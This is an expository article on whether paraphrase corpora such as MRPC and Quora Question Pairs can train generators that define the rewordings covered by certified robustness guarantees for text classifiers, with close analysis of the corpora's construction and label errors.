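# Paraphrase corpora as training data for learned text perturbation sets

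## How sentence pairs can define the rewordings a guarantee covers

A paraphrase corpus is a collection of sentence pairs that mean the same thing or are labelled by whether they do. Researchers build these corpora mainly to train and test software that recognises or writes paraphrases, but the pairs may also help them study robustness. A text classifier sorts texts into fixed classes, such as positive and negative film reviews, and it is robust if its answer stays the same when someone rewords the input without changing the meaning. Proving that a classifier is robust requires first stating exactly which rewordings count. Nobody has a formula for those, but many paraphrase pairs together might define them by example.

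### Perturbation sets, threat models and certificates

In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) let an attacker replace any word of a film review with a similar one. If the review contains "made one of the best films", the attacker can change "made" to "delivered", "best" to "better" or "finest", and "films" to "movies" or "cinema". The perturbation set S(x) contains the original review x and every version the attacker can build this way, and a model has to give the same answer for all of them. S(x) is therefore the threat model, which states the changes an adversary may make. In their illustration, a network rates the original review as positive and a version with "delivered one of the better movies" as negative.

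The median film review in IMDB, a standard test collection, has 10³¹ permitted versions, so trying them one at a time cannot show that a model is safe. A certificate proves, either with certainty or with a stated confidence, that a model's prediction for one input stays the same over the whole perturbation set. Jia and colleagues drew a box around the vectors of all the words allowed at each position, then computed lower and upper bounds on the value of each unit in the network, layer by layer. If even the worst final value gives the right class, no member of S(x) can change the prediction. The boxes are larger than the set, so the method sometimes fails to certify a robust model, but it never certifies one that is not robust. Models trained using these bounds kept 75% accuracy on IMDB against adversarially chosen substitutions, compared with 8% for normally trained models.

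Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, give an example showing that a failed attack doesn't prove a classifier robust. Replacing up to three characters with neighbouring ones on the keyboard gives 2,951 variants of the sentence "you've seen them a million times". A standard attack program found none that changed the classifier's answer, but checking all of them found one, with "sern" for "seen".

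A certificate covers only the texts in S(x), and it can be valid even if S(x) is a poor choice. A classifier that answers "positive" to every text earns a certificate for every input, whatever the set. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) makes the same point about embeddings, the numerical vectors that represent texts. An encoder that maps every text to the same vector is perfectly stable but useless. The paper therefore declares two families of edits. The first preserves meaning and should barely move the vector. The second changes meaning (a negation, a swapped name, a reversal of who did what to whom) and should move the vector substantially. Most work on certified robustness declares only the first family.

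Earlier certified defences for text took their perturbation sets from synonym lists, which were seldom written by hand. Jia and colleagues used up to eight nearest neighbours of each word in a word-vector space, and Huang and colleagues took synonyms from the paraphrase database PPDB. *S-GBT* (2026) still took its synonym sets from nearest neighbours.

Swapping single words cannot turn "one of the best films" into "few films are better". Huang and colleagues explicitly exclude such paraphrases from their specification. In *NLP Verification*, Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024) tabulate sixteen earlier methods, all of which use either edits to characters or words, or a ball of vectors around the input.

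Jia and colleagues tested treating words as equivalent whenever a chain of neighbours in the word lists connected them. This put 19,122 of 50,000 words in a single class, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible". Since words linked by a chain can differ this much in meaning, Jia and colleagues defined every substitution relative to the original sentence. A set built from paraphrase pairs also needs to be defined relative to the original sentence.

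### Learning the set from pairs

Image researchers face a version of this problem, since no equation describes what fog does to a photograph. Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning Perturbation Sets for Robust Machine Learning*, proposed to learn the perturbation set from data. One collects pairs (x, x̃) in which x̃ is an altered version of x, and trains a generator g on them. The generator takes an example x and a code z, which is a list of k numbers, and returns an altered version of x. Different codes give different alterations. The learned perturbation set is everything the generator returns for codes up to a certain length ε:

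S(x) = { g(z, x) : ‖z‖ ≤ ε }

A ball of codes is mathematically simple, even when the set of foggy images it produces is not. Existing methods for attacking, training and certifying classifiers over balls of small noise work on the codes with almost no change.

Wong and Kolter define two properties for checking a learned set against real data. One is the *necessary subset property*. A set S(x) has this property for a pair (x, x̃), at approximation error δ, if some member x′ of S(x) satisfies d(x′, x̃) < δ, where d is a chosen distance. To check this in practice, one searches the ball for the code whose output is closest to x̃. Of the two, this property is the one that matters for worst-case guarantees, because a set without it would leave out alterations that really occur.

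Let p_ε be a probability distribution over the codes in the ball, and let the generator's output θ = g(z, x) determine a distribution p_θ over examples. The *sufficient likelihood property* holds at level δ if the average of p_θ(x̃) over codes drawn from p_ε is at least δ. A larger δ is better here, unlike in the other definition. A set with this property is useful for generating extra training examples because typical draws from it resemble real alterations.

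Both properties depend only on the observed pairs, so a perturbation set that contained every possible image would perfectly satisfy the necessary subset property.

### The training objective and Theorem 1

Wong and Kolter's generator is part of a conditional variational autoencoder, a model with three networks. The encoder receives both x and x̃ and returns a normal distribution over codes, q(z | x̃, x), with mean μ(x̃, x) and standard deviation σ(x̃, x). The prior network receives only x and returns another normal distribution over codes, p(z | x), with mean μ(x) and standard deviation σ(x). The decoder receives a code and x, and returns a normal distribution p(x̃ | z, x) that has the generator's output g(z, x) as its centre and a variance of one in every direction. Training maximises the right-hand side of

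log p(x̃ | x) ≥ E_q[ log p(x̃ | z, x) ] − KL( q(z | x̃, x) ‖ p(z | x) )

The goal of training is to increase the left-hand side, the log-probability of the altered example given the original. Computing it directly would require summing over all codes, so training maximizes a lower bound instead.

The term E_q[ log p(x̃ | z, x) ] measures how well the decoder reconstructs x̃ from the codes the encoder produces for the pair. Because the decoder is Gaussian, log p(x̃ | z, x) equals −½‖x̃ − g(z, x)‖² minus a constant, so raising it is equivalent to lowering the squared error.

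The KL term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution departs from another. It is large when the encoder puts its codes where the prior network gives them little probability. Only x is available at the time of use, so the learned set is a ball around the prior's mean, stretched by the prior's standard deviation: z = μ(x) + u·σ(x), with ‖u‖ ≤ ε. Without the KL penalty, the code that reproduces x̃ could lie well outside that ball.

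Theorem 1 connects this objective to the necessary subset property. Suppose that for a pair (x, x̃) training has raised the reconstruction term to at least R, and has lowered the KL term to at most ½ΣKᵢ, where ½Kᵢ limits the share of the i-th coordinate of the code. Let r be the radius of the ball that holds a share 1 − α of a standard normal distribution in k dimensions, and let m be the number of values in an example. Then some code z satisfies

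‖(z − μ(x)) / σ(x)‖ ≤ ε and ‖g(z, x) − x̃‖² ≤ δ, with

ε = B·r + √(ΣKᵢ) and δ = −(2R + m log 2π) / (1 − α)

Here B is a constant that depends on the Kᵢ and approaches one as they approach zero. In words, if the model reconstructs the altered example well from codes close to those the prior network predicts, the learned set contains a close copy of that example.

The proof uses the numerator of δ, which is an upper limit on the average squared error over the encoder's codes. A ball around the encoder's mean holds a share 1 − α of the probability. If every code in the ball had an error above the limit divided by 1 − α, the average would exceed the limit, so at least one code in the ball has an error at or below this value. The KL bound limits how far the encoder's mean and spread can differ from the prior's, and this gives ε.

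A companion theorem for the sufficient likelihood property bounds the average error over the whole ball, but its bound is larger by a factor that grows exponentially with r and the Kᵢ. Both results apply to pairs on which the model reaches the stated thresholds. For new pairs, one has to measure whether it does.

Neither theorem limits how far the set can extend beyond real alterations. Wong and Kolter acknowledge this and illustrate it with a spike function of height a and width 2/a². As a grows, the function's average under a normal distribution approaches zero while its peak rises without limit. Similarly, a generator can reconstruct every observed pair almost perfectly and still turn a nearby code into an output far from any real alteration. For attacks on image classifiers, they think a set that is too large is generally better than one that is too small, because the smaller set would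 understate what an adversary can do.

### The model case: corrupted photographs

The clearest demonstration uses CIFAR10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, and a published set of standard corruptions. Wong and Kolter chose twelve of these corruptions, including motion blur, snow, fog, pixelation and JPEG compression. They applied each one at its highest severity to 50,000 training photographs, which gave 600,000 pairs of original and corrupted photographs.

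On test images, the learned set contained a member at a mean squared error of 0.005 from the truly corrupted photograph. A random member was at 0.029 on average, and the most distant member a search found was at 0.17. Wong and Kolter set the radius ε to the largest distance between the encoder's mean and the prior's mean across the held-out pairs, which was 28. Half of these distances were within 3.9 and three quarters within 10.2, so much of the ball's extent is needed only to cover a minority of pairs. With sentence pairs, a single mislabelled pair could in principle enlarge the ball for every input.

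A classifier trained against the worst members of the set kept 66.1% accuracy under attack at radius 3.9, compared with 37.2% for one trained simply on the corrupted photographs and 17.8% for one with standard training. These figures come from attacks, so they are upper limits on true robustness. To get certificates, Wong and Kolter used randomized smoothing, which adds random noise to the code many times, classifies each resulting image and takes a majority vote. If the winning class is frequent enough, a theorem guarantees that no shift of the code within a computable radius can change the vote, with a 0.1% chance of error per image. The model with the heaviest noise had certificates for 39.4% of test images at radius 3.9, but no model had any at radius 10.2.

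A certificate out to 3.9 in a ball of radius 28 can be described in plain words, small as it sounds, because each type of corruption occupied its own range of code lengths. A ball of radius 5, for example, contains all the motion blur, defocus blur and JPEG compression but leaves out fog, frost and snow. This description is possible because every training pair was labelled with the corruption that produced it, whereas a pair of sentences marked "same meaning" has no label for the type of rewording.

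Others have since built on the framework. Wu, Tagomori and colleagues (2022) joined the generator and the classifier into a single network and proved properties of that network without random sampling, in *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts*. *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* includes a benchmark of that form with sheared handwritten digits. *Interpretable but Fragile?* (2026) applies smoothing in a generator's code space to classifiers that base their predictions on named concepts.

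### What changes when the pairs are sentences

The certificate also holds for text. Randomized smoothing applies to the function from a code to a class, so the argument is the same whether the generator returns pixels or words. But the certified set may not match the rewordings people actually use, and the first reason is where the sentence pairs come from.

A program that adds fog to a photograph of a ship produces a foggy photograph of the same ship, so nobody has to judge whether the two images match. No comparable program exists for sentences, so every text pair relies on a person's judgement or a machine's approximation of it. Casadio and colleagues asked two annotators to rate 290 pairs of original and altered sentences, drawn from medical questions and from questions about whether the speaker is a robot. The annotators agreed moderately on similarity of meaning. On whether the altered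 sentence still belonged to its class, their agreement coefficient was 0.29, where 1 would be perfect, though Casadio and colleagues attribute this partly to an ambiguous class definition. A rewording can also stay close in meaning but change class. One original sentence supposes that computers can have emotions and asks whether "you" are then a machine or a real person, while its rewording asks the same question about "it", the computer. Both annotators rated the two as close in meaning but judged that the class had changed, since the new sentence no longer asks about the listener.

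Even careful judges need a rule for deciding whether two texts are equivalent, and papers use different ones. *Brittlebench* (2026) counts two texts as equivalent if the expected answer stays the same. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) requires two model judges to agree that a rewording asks the same thing with the same assumptions, and a separate model to find that each version follows from the other. These rules will admit different pairs. For example, "What is the capital of France?" and "Which city is the seat of the French president?" have the same answer but ask different things, so only the first rule should accept them.

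Paraphrase corpora differ from the image data in two further ways that probably matter less than they seem to. First, paraphrase pairs have no clean original, since either sentence could be the altered one. Wong and Kolter tested this on photographs by training on pairs in which both images were corrupted. The error of the encoder's best estimate rose from 0.005 to 0.019, but a search of the ball still found a member with an error of 0.007. Second, corpora tend to have few paraphrases per sentence, whereas CIFAR10 had twelve corruptions per image. In an experiment with rotated, scaled and shifted handwritten digits, training on one altered version per digit gave as low an error as training on an unlimited supply. This is only partly encouraging for text, because any digit can be rotated, whereas the possible rewordings of a sentence depend on the sentence.

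The Gaussian decoder is a deeper difficulty. A text generator assigns each sentence a probability, usually as the product of the probabilities of its words in order, and squared error has no place in that. Theorem 1 can still be adapted. Its proof uses the Gaussian form at one step only, to convert log-probability into squared error, and the averaging argument holds for any quantity that is never negative. Minus the log-probability of a sentence is such a quantity. Putting it in place of squared error gives a text version, which Wong and Kolter do not state: within the same radius ε there is a code z for which

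p(x̃ | z, x) ≥ exp( R / (1 − α) )

This guarantee is much weaker than it looks. For example, if the decoder loses one unit of natural log-probability per word on a twelve-word paraphrase, then R = −12, and with α = 0.05 the guaranteed probability is about three in a million. A decoder that returns the most likely sentence for each code may never return this paraphrase. It is certain to do so only if the guaranteed probability exceeds one half, which at this α requires a loss below 0.66 for the whole sentence. Alternatively, S(x) could include every sentence with a probability above three in a million, but that could admit up to about 300,000 sentences per code.

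One could return to distances and require that S(x) contain a member close to x̃. For photographs, a small δ barely changes what a viewer sees, and a ship still looks like a ship after a squared error of 0.005. For text, someone has to choose the distance, and the obvious candidates are poor guides to meaning. Inserting "not" is a tiny edit, but it can reverse what a sentence says. *perturber* (2026), a tool that makes meaning-preserving changes to text, uses a language model to judge whether meaning survived, and reports that edit distance was nearly unrelated to those judgments. Distances between sentence embeddings follow meaning better, but Casadio and colleagues found that the share of rewordings passing a fixed similarity threshold varied by up to 15% with the choice of embedding model, and that human ratings were much less favourable than the pass rates. Treating a small δ as harmless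 for text therefore requires separate evidence that the chosen distance tracks meaning.

Sentences also can't be blended the way images can. Any list of pixel values is an image, and a code halfway between fog and blur decodes to a picture with a little of each. Halfway between two paraphrases, the decoder must still return a sentence, but the training objective doesn't ensure that it is a third paraphrase. *SPARTA* (2025) describes a method that samples around a sentence's code in this way, with an added training term meant to preserve meaning. Autoencoders trained on Quora questions will provide direct evidence of how often meaning survives. One advantage of a text generator over the older practice of certifying a region of embedding space is that its outputs are sentences people can read. Casadio and colleagues point out that usually only a tiny fraction of the vectors in such a region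 correspond to any sentence, and that people cannot tell what the region contains.

Including too much in a learned set does more harm in text than in images. If a learned image set includes fog heavier than any in the data, the classifier faces a harder test than necessary. If a learned text set includes a sentence with a different meaning, the classifier can earn its certificate only by giving the wrong answer to that sentence, a fault known as over-invariance. Wong and Kolter's preference for the larger set therefore does not carry over to text. Wu and colleagues accept that a guarantee of this kind is only as good as the generator, and suggest examining each counterexample to see whether the classifier or the generator is at fault. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) repeats the caution and recommends that people also validate the changes the generator has captured.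 Reading the generator's outputs can expose sentences that don't belong in the set, but finding what the set lacks requires looking at the sentence pairs.

### Four questions for a corpus

The kinds of change a generator learns from a paraphrase corpus depend on how the corpus's makers found the sentence pairs. These changes may or may not resemble what an adversary would write.

A corpus's labelling criterion, the rule for deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing, also defines "same meaning" in any certificate built on that corpus.

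It matters how often the labels are wrong by that rule, because the necessary subset property applies to mislabeled pairs too. A generator that fits its data well will reproduce them along with the correct ones.

A rewording that nobody collected places no condition on the generator, so the guarantee may well not cover an attacker who uses it. It therefore matters which kinds of text and which kinds of change are missing from the corpus.

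## MRPC: news sentences judged roughly equivalent

The Microsoft Research Paraphrase Corpus (MRPC) contains 5,801 pairs of English news sentences, each with a yes-or-no label for whether the two mean the same. Dolan and Brockett describe how they built the corpus and acknowledge its limits in *Automatically Constructing a Corpus of Sentential Paraphrases* (2005). News suited this purpose because many outlets report the same event, so sentences with the same meaning appear without anyone trying to paraphrase.

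### From 13 million candidates to 5,801 pairs

Dolan and Brockett began with 32,408 clusters of web news articles grouped by topic. They paired two sentences from the same cluster if the sentences had similar lengths and differed by at most 20 word edits. They also paired two if each was among the first three sentences of its article and the shorter was more than half as long as the longer. This gave 13,127,938 pairs.

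They then kept only articles whose author and copyright holder their software could identify, which removed much of the material. Both sentences had to be 5 to 40 words long, with the shorter at least two thirds the length of the longer. They had to share at least three words and differ by at least eight, counting every distinct word that appears in only one of the two. These rules left 49,375 pairs.

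Dolan and Brockett next filtered the pairs with a classifier trained on 10,000 other news pairs, which two people had labelled by hand, 2,968 of them as paraphrases. The classifier used features such as shared words, relative length, and synonyms from WordNet and the Encarta Thesaurus. They set it to accept too many pairs because they wanted near misses as well as paraphrases. It accepted 20,574 pairs, and they drew 5,801 of these at random for human judges to assess.

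The judges could reject pairs but not add them. A rewording with few shared words and no synonyms the classifier could recognize probably had little chance of reaching the judges.

Two judges rated each pair, and a third settled disagreements. They accepted 3,900 pairs, or 67%. The first two judges agreed 84% of the time, so the third decided roughly 930 pairs. Dolan and Brockett report a kappa of 62, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 100 is perfect. Chance agreement is high here, since two judges who each accepted 67% of pairs at random would agree on about 56% of them. The corpus gives only the majority verdict, so unanimous and disputed pairs count equally when a generator is trained on the positive pairs.

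### A deliberately loose criterion

The judges decided whether two sentences, at a high level, "mean the same thing". Dolan and Brockett mostly let each judge decide how much mismatch to allow. A stricter standard would require each sentence to imply the other. According to Dolan and Brockett, most pairs judged equivalent have only "mostly bidirectional entailments", meaning that one sentence contains information that the other lacks or gives differently.

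They chose this criterion because requiring full mutual implication would have left them with almost identical sentences, such as two reports of a record high for the euro that differ in "price" and "level" and in the order of a few words. They wanted larger rewordings, which in news usually come with differences in content. One of their few examples of a complex and full paraphrase describes the sale of a Renoir painting for $23.5 million, with "paid" changed to "nabbed" and the phrases reordered. Even this pair differs in content as printed, because the second sentence is missing the word "million".

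Stricter instructions made the judging worse. When Dolan and Brockett added a checkbox for pairs in which one sentence fully implied the other, the judges became frustrated, worked more slowly and agreed less. Giving them lists of grammatical changes to ignore mostly caused agreement to collapse. The 84% figure therefore measures agreement on the loose question, and is weak evidence of how well the same judges would have agreed on a strict one.

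### Facts a generator would learn to add or drop

Both judges accepted "Charles O. Prince, 53, was named as Mr. Weill's successor" as roughly equivalent to a longer version that begins "Mr. Weill's longtime confidant". The longer sentence implies the shorter one, but not vice versa. Either sentence can serve as the original in training, so a generator would learn both to remove the description of Prince as a confidant and to add it.

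The generator can easily learn to drop a fact, but to add one it has to produce "longtime confidant" from a sentence that doesn't mention or imply it. The encoder can store the missing fact in the code during training, but for a new sentence the same code may make the generator invent a relationship. This doesn't matter for a classifier that sorts news by topic, but one that flags appointments of friends and relatives would have to give the same answer with and without the added phrase to be certified, even though that phrase is what it should detect.

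Dolan and Brockett's widest example is four sentences about the genome of the organism that causes Sudden Oak Death, a tree disease. Any two would have counted as paraphrases.

| Sentence | Who did the work | What the sentence calls the cause | Other details |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | US scientists | fungal pathogen behind Sudden Oak Death | none |
| 2 | researchers | blight-causing culprit | announced on Thursday |
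| 3 | scientists | virulent pathogen, disease unnamed | killed tens of thousands of native California oaks |
| 4 | Joint Genome Institute, in the East Bay | diseases that cause the sudden death of oaks | announced on Thursday |

A generator that turns the third sentence into the first drops the death toll and the state, and adds that the pathogen is a fungus. To turn the first into the fourth, it has to add the name of an institute and a day. These additions are true here because all four sentences report the same event, but nothing in the training objective would make such additions true for a new input.

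One of the few firm rules had a similar effect. It required judges to treat a pronoun or short description as equivalent to the full form, however different the wording. In one example "SCC" becomes "the company", and in another "this possibility" corresponds to "a non-aggression treaty". In the original articles, the expressions in each pair refer to the same thing. A generator that sees only one sentence can fairly safely replace "SCC" with "the company", but to replace "the company" with a name it has to guess which company is meant.

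The judges' threshold also varied from pair to pair. In one pair from a copy of the corpus on Hugging Face, a site for sharing datasets and models, the first sentence says that money meant for some of the nation's poorest residents was lost, stolen or never collected over more than a century. The second omits whom the money was meant for, and the pair is labeled negative, although the judges accepted the omission of "longtime confidant" in another pair. *Re-examining Machine Translation Metrics for Paraphrase Identification* (Madnani, Tetreault and Chodorow, 2012) found that judges penalized a missing attribution, such as "Smith said", in some pairs but not others. It also found negative pairs that differed only in a pronoun or short description, contrary to the explicit rule.

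### Numbers and dates the judges never saw

Before the judges saw the sentences, Dolan and Brockett replaced several classes of names and values with tags, turning "Tuesday" into %%DAY%% and "$10,000" into %%MONEY%%. They restored the original text for the release. A judge who saw %%MONEY%% in both sentences could not tell whether the sums matched, so the released labels do not reflect whether such figures agree.

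In some of the resulting positive pairs, the two sentences contradict each other. Madnani and colleagues quote a pair in which one sentence gives a company's expected expenses as about $2.3 billion and the other gives expected research and development spending as $4.4 billion. Liu and Soh (2022), in *Towards Better Characterization of Paraphrases*, give a pair about a share price on the New York Stock Exchange. In one sentence the stock gained $2.11, or about 11%, and closed at $21.51; in the other it gained $1.63, or 8%, and reached $21.03. In a pair on Hugging Face, the Aspen Fire in Arizona burned more than 12,400 acres in one sentence and 11,400 in the other, with most of the remaining words the same.

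The tags did not hide every difference. Another pair on Hugging Face gives $2.5 billion and $1.8 billion for the same sale of a supermarket chain and has a negative label. Only the second sentence mentions an earlier purchase of the chain, which the judges could have noticed even with the sums hidden.

Liu and Soh used software to look for mismatches in names, dates and quantities, and found at least one in 3,016 of the 3,900 positive pairs (77%). That figure overstates the number of contradictions because it includes details that one sentence leaves out. A better guide is the 476 pairs (12% of the positives) in which they could repair the only mismatch by copying one quantity from one sentence into the other. This count presumably excludes contradictory pairs with several conflicting values, like the one about the share price.

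A generator cannot predict "11,400" from a sentence containing "12,400". To reproduce such pairs, it has to learn that it may replace a figure, with the code determining the replacement. A classifier that flags fires larger than 12,000 acres should label these two figures differently. If the learned set for the Aspen sentence contains both, the classifier can be certified on that set only if it gets one of them wrong. Putting the tags back before training and having the generator copy each value from its input would prevent many of the altered figures, but it would not help with pairs that attach the same kind of value to different things, such as total expenses and research spending.

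*Introducing TrGLUE and SentiTurca* (2025), which presents a set of Turkish language benchmarks, describes a paraphrase corpus modelled on MRPC whose annotators saw the raw sentence pairs. They accepted about 1,600 of 5,180 pairs, or 31%, less than half of MRPC's share. The language, candidate pairs and guidelines also differed, so it is unclear how much of the gap is due to the tags.

### Rewordings that the filters exclude

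The requirement of eight differing words was meant to remove typing errors, differences between British and American spelling, and light editing. The two euro sentences differ by only five words and would fail it. Such small edits are the easiest for an attacker to make, and the synonym-based certificates discussed earlier are designed to cover changes of about this size. A guarantee based on MRPC may well be weakest against these edits, which the older guarantees handle best.

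The corpus contains some small edits by accident, because the filter let through pairs that its description suggests it would exclude. By the same count, the two sentences about Charles Prince differ by three words, and a positive pair on Hugging Face about a competition for a World Trade Center memorial differs by six.

At the other extreme, the filters exclude any paraphrase with fewer than three words in common. "This film bored me completely" and "I found that movie utterly tedious" mean much the same but share no words, so the filters would exclude them. Dolan and Brockett regret losing such pairs, which they call in many ways the most interesting. They cite other researchers who measured the corpus's mean lexical overlap, the share of words that two sentences have in common, at 0.7.

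*Contextualizing the Limits of Model & Evaluation Dataset Curation on Semantic Similarity* (2023) also found that pairs with more shared vocabulary were more likely to be labelled positive, although the correlation was modest. Training only on the positive pairs would therefore favour rewordings that stay close to the original words. The same paper rates more than 88% of MRPC's pairs at a college reading level or above and notes that they contain many names, numbers and technical terms. MRPC gives a generator no examples of how people reword film reviews or customer complaints, which read quite differently.

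Dolan and Brockett concluded that these gaps and the corpus's small size perhaps made it unsuitable for direct use in training. They expected it to be used mainly for testing software that recognises paraphrases.

### Later re-annotations

The number of wrong labels in MRPC depends almost entirely on the rule that replaces the original one. The strictest human re-annotation is *ParaTag* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2022), which accepted a pair only if every unit of meaning in each sentence had a counterpart in the other. Annotators highlighted the shortest stretches of text that had no counterpart. Of 1,604 pairs with a positive MRPC label, 90% received at least one highlight, so about 1,440 labels would change. In a pair about a new Linux kernel, for example, annotators highlighted "most customers" in one sentence and "major Linux distributors" in the other.

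The original judges never applied this rule, and most of them would probably accept the Linux pair again, so that 90% is not a rate of label noise. It does mean a certificate based on MRPC's positives cannot guarantee "same meaning" in the strict sense. Keeping only the pairs that pass would leave about 160 of the 1,604, very few for training a generator. The strict task did prove workable, however. Agreement on the highlighted words in MRPC pairs reached a kappa of 0.61, even though the checkbox for one-way implication had failed in 2005. Marking the differences may be easier than deciding whether they matter. For *Constructing Corpora for the Development and Evaluation of Paraphrase Systems* (2008), Cohn, Callison-Burch and Lapata had already asked annotators to link corresponding words in 300 positive pairs and leave unmatched information unlinked, but they did not relabel the pairs.

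Wang and colleagues also generated paraphrase pairs with GPT-3, a language model from 2020, by prompting it with 20 example pairs at a time, at first from MRPC and later from their own annotated data. In the first pool they annotated, which combined MRPC and GPT-3 pairs, only 9.5% had no highlights. GPT-3's weaknesses may account for much of this, but examples that added and dropped facts may also have led it to do the same.

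Automatic checks give much lower or much less certain figures. Klemen and Robnik-Šikonja (2021), in *Extracting and filtering paraphrases by bridging natural language inference and paraphrasing*, trained classifiers to recognise paraphrases, ran them on each positive pair with its sentences in reverse order, and flagged the pairs that the classifier rejected. Depending on the model and threshold, this flagged between 83 and 230 of the 3,900 positives, or 2% to 6%. They checked flagged pairs by hand and found that about nine in ten did not have exactly the same meaning. The low count is weak evidence about the remaining pairs, because the classifiers were trained on MRPC's own labels and presumably learned its loose criterion.

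Liu and Soh relabelled a positive pair as negative whenever it had a mismatched name, date or quantity that their software could not repair. They report 2,064 changed labels, 53% of the positives. Subtracting the 476 pairs they repaired from the 3,016 mismatched pairs gives 2,540, but their ratio of positive to negative pairs fits the lower number. No human judged the relabelled pairs individually, and the rule would also reject harmless omissions. A large language model trained on the revised labels did better on PAWS, a corpus whose sentence pairs share most of their words but often differ in meaning. Its F1 score, which reflects both missed paraphrases and false alarms, rose from 30.8 to 55.2. The revision also turned a mostly positive corpus into a mostly negative one, so cleaner labels may not explain the whole gain.

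*ETPC* (2018), by the linguists Kovatchev, Martí and Salamó, is the most detailed re-annotation of MRPC. It marks the kinds of change in all 5,801 pairs, building on an earlier University of Barcelona annotation of the positive pairs. In positive pairs, additions and deletions made up 26% of the annotations, and substitutions of one word, phrase or name for a similar one made up 25%. Changes such as active to passive accounted for 0.7%. Training a generator on MRPC would therefore give it many examples of added facts and swapped words, but few of sentences with changed grammatical structure. Additions and deletions were also the most common reason for a negative label, and changed the meaning in 65.5% of the negative pairs. Many positives thus differ from negatives in how much a missing fact matters, which the judges decided case by case.

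The released ETPC data includes its own paraphrase label beside the original MRPC label, according to its Hugging Face description. In 19 consecutive pairs on Hugging Face, MRPC labels 14 as paraphrases, and ETPC labels three of those as non-paraphrases. One of the three is the Aspen Fire pair, where the annotation marks the two acreages as the mismatch. Nineteen pairs are too few to estimate a rate for the whole corpus.

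These annotations could also label the types of change in MRPC's pairs, as Wong and Kolter's photographs were labelled. In principle, one could then train a generator on the pairs and check which codes add facts, which swap names and which only reorder phrases. This is difficult because a typical MRPC pair combines several kinds of change, while each photograph had only one corruption.

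## Quora Question Pairs: questions that the same answer would satisfy

In 2017 Quora, a website where users answer each other's questions, released Quora Question Pairs (QQP), a corpus for training software to spot duplicate questions. *Natural Language Understanding with the Quora Question Pairs Dataset* (Sharma, Graesser and colleagues, 2019) counts 404,290 pairs, of which 149,263 (36.9%) are labeled positive. That gives a generator about 38 times as many positive pairs as MRPC. The questions are also closer to everyday language than news reports are, and they average about 13 words (Shakeel, Karim and Khan, 2019, *A Multi-cascaded Model with Data Augmentation for Enhanced Paraphrase Detection*). But QQP contains only questions, so like MRPC it has no reviews or complaints.

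### How Quora chose the pairs

Quora wants one page for each logically distinct question, so that readers can find all the answers in one place. For example, Quora says in its announcement of the dataset that a question asking for the most populous state in the USA should share a page with one asking which state has the most people, because the intent behind them is identical.

Quora's original sampling method returned far more duplicates than non-duplicates, so the company added negative pairs. Some came from the site's "related questions", which cover similar topics without being equivalent. The 36.9% duplicate rate therefore depends on how many negatives Quora chose to add, and is a poor measure of how often people repeat each other's questions. Quora also warns that the sample does not represent what its users ask, partly because it combines pairs from different sources and partly because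 Quora removed some material, such as questions with extremely long details.

A generator learns only from the positive pairs, so the added negatives matter little to it. The original sampling method matters more, but Quora did not explain it in the announcement. Dolan and Brockett described MRPC's filters closely enough to show which rewordings they exclude, but for QQP one can only guess. If Quora searched for shared words to find candidates, it would have missed duplicates with few words in common. Sharma and colleagues' results do show one gap. Their best classifier added up word vectors and ignored word order, yet it was right 83.4% of the time. Order therefore seems to matter little in QQP, and models trained on it do badly on the reordered sentences in PAWS.

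The organisers of a Kaggle machine learning competition on the data called its labels "inherently subjective" and "not 100% accurate", according to the description reproduced in NodePit's *JKISeason3-30*. They believed that the labels were a reasonable consensus on the whole, but might often not be for an individual pair. Unreliable individual labels are tolerable in a benchmark score, which averages over thousands of pairs, but not in a worst-case guarantee.

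### Same intent, different meaning

Two questions count as duplicates in QQP if they have the same intent, which in practice means that one answer would satisfy both. Le, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Improve Quora Question Pair Dataset for Question Similarity Task*, use a strict version of this rule, in which any adequate answer to either question must also be adequate for the other.

Copies of the corpus on Hugging Face contain many positive pairs whose questions differ in meaning, although questions with the same intent usually mean the same thing. One pair matches a question about losing weight in 14 days with a question about losing weight quickly. The same advice about diet and exercise might satisfy both users, but a classifier that flags requests for crash diets should probably flag only the 14-day version. Another pair matches a request for your ten favourite horror films with a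 request for some of the best ones. In Hugging Face's *fair glue qqp*, a question about your favourite self-help book and how it changed your life is labelled a duplicate of a question about which self-help books to read. A generator trained on such pairs would learn to turn a request for a personal story into a request for recommendations, and vice versa.

Treating questions as equivalent when the same answer would satisfy them is sensible for a system that looks up stored answers. A certificate based on this definition would guarantee that people who need the same answer get the same treatment. That would be the wrong guarantee for a classifier that separates requests for opinions from requests for facts.

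Some positive pairs satisfy the rule in only one direction. One positive pair on Hugging Face matches a question about the best free things to do in New York City with one about the best thing to do there. A list of free museums answers both questions, but an expensive restaurant answers only the general one. Another positive pair there matches a question about how you felt on your first date with one that also asks when the date was. Any full answer to the longer question covers the shorter one, but an answer to the shorter one may not say when the date was.

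The annotators also applied the rule unevenly. They gave negative labels to changing "free" to "best" when the city was Dublin and to replacing Argentina with Peru in a question about volunteering. Yet Le and colleagues found a positive pair in which one user wants a McDonald's franchise and the other wants a franchise from INOX, an Indian cinema chain. In another, one question compares temperatures in the Sahara with those in the Gobi, and the other compares them with those in Dasht-e Kavir, a desert in Iran. QQP's annotators presumably saw the names, whereas MRPC's judges saw tags in place of many names and figures.

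### Wrong labels in both directions

Sharma and colleagues found wrong labels while studying their classifiers' mistakes. The mislabeled positive pairs include "How fast are use submarines?" with "How fast is a nuclear submarine?", and "What programming languages do what?" with "What do all programming languages do?" The mislabeled negative pairs include "What bird is this?" with "What is this bird?", and two questions about the difference between Pepsi and Coca-Cola, one of which asks whether there is any. The team did not estimate how common such errors are, but suggested that a crowd vote on the labels could show this. Shakeel and colleagues found 30 negative pairs of identical texts.

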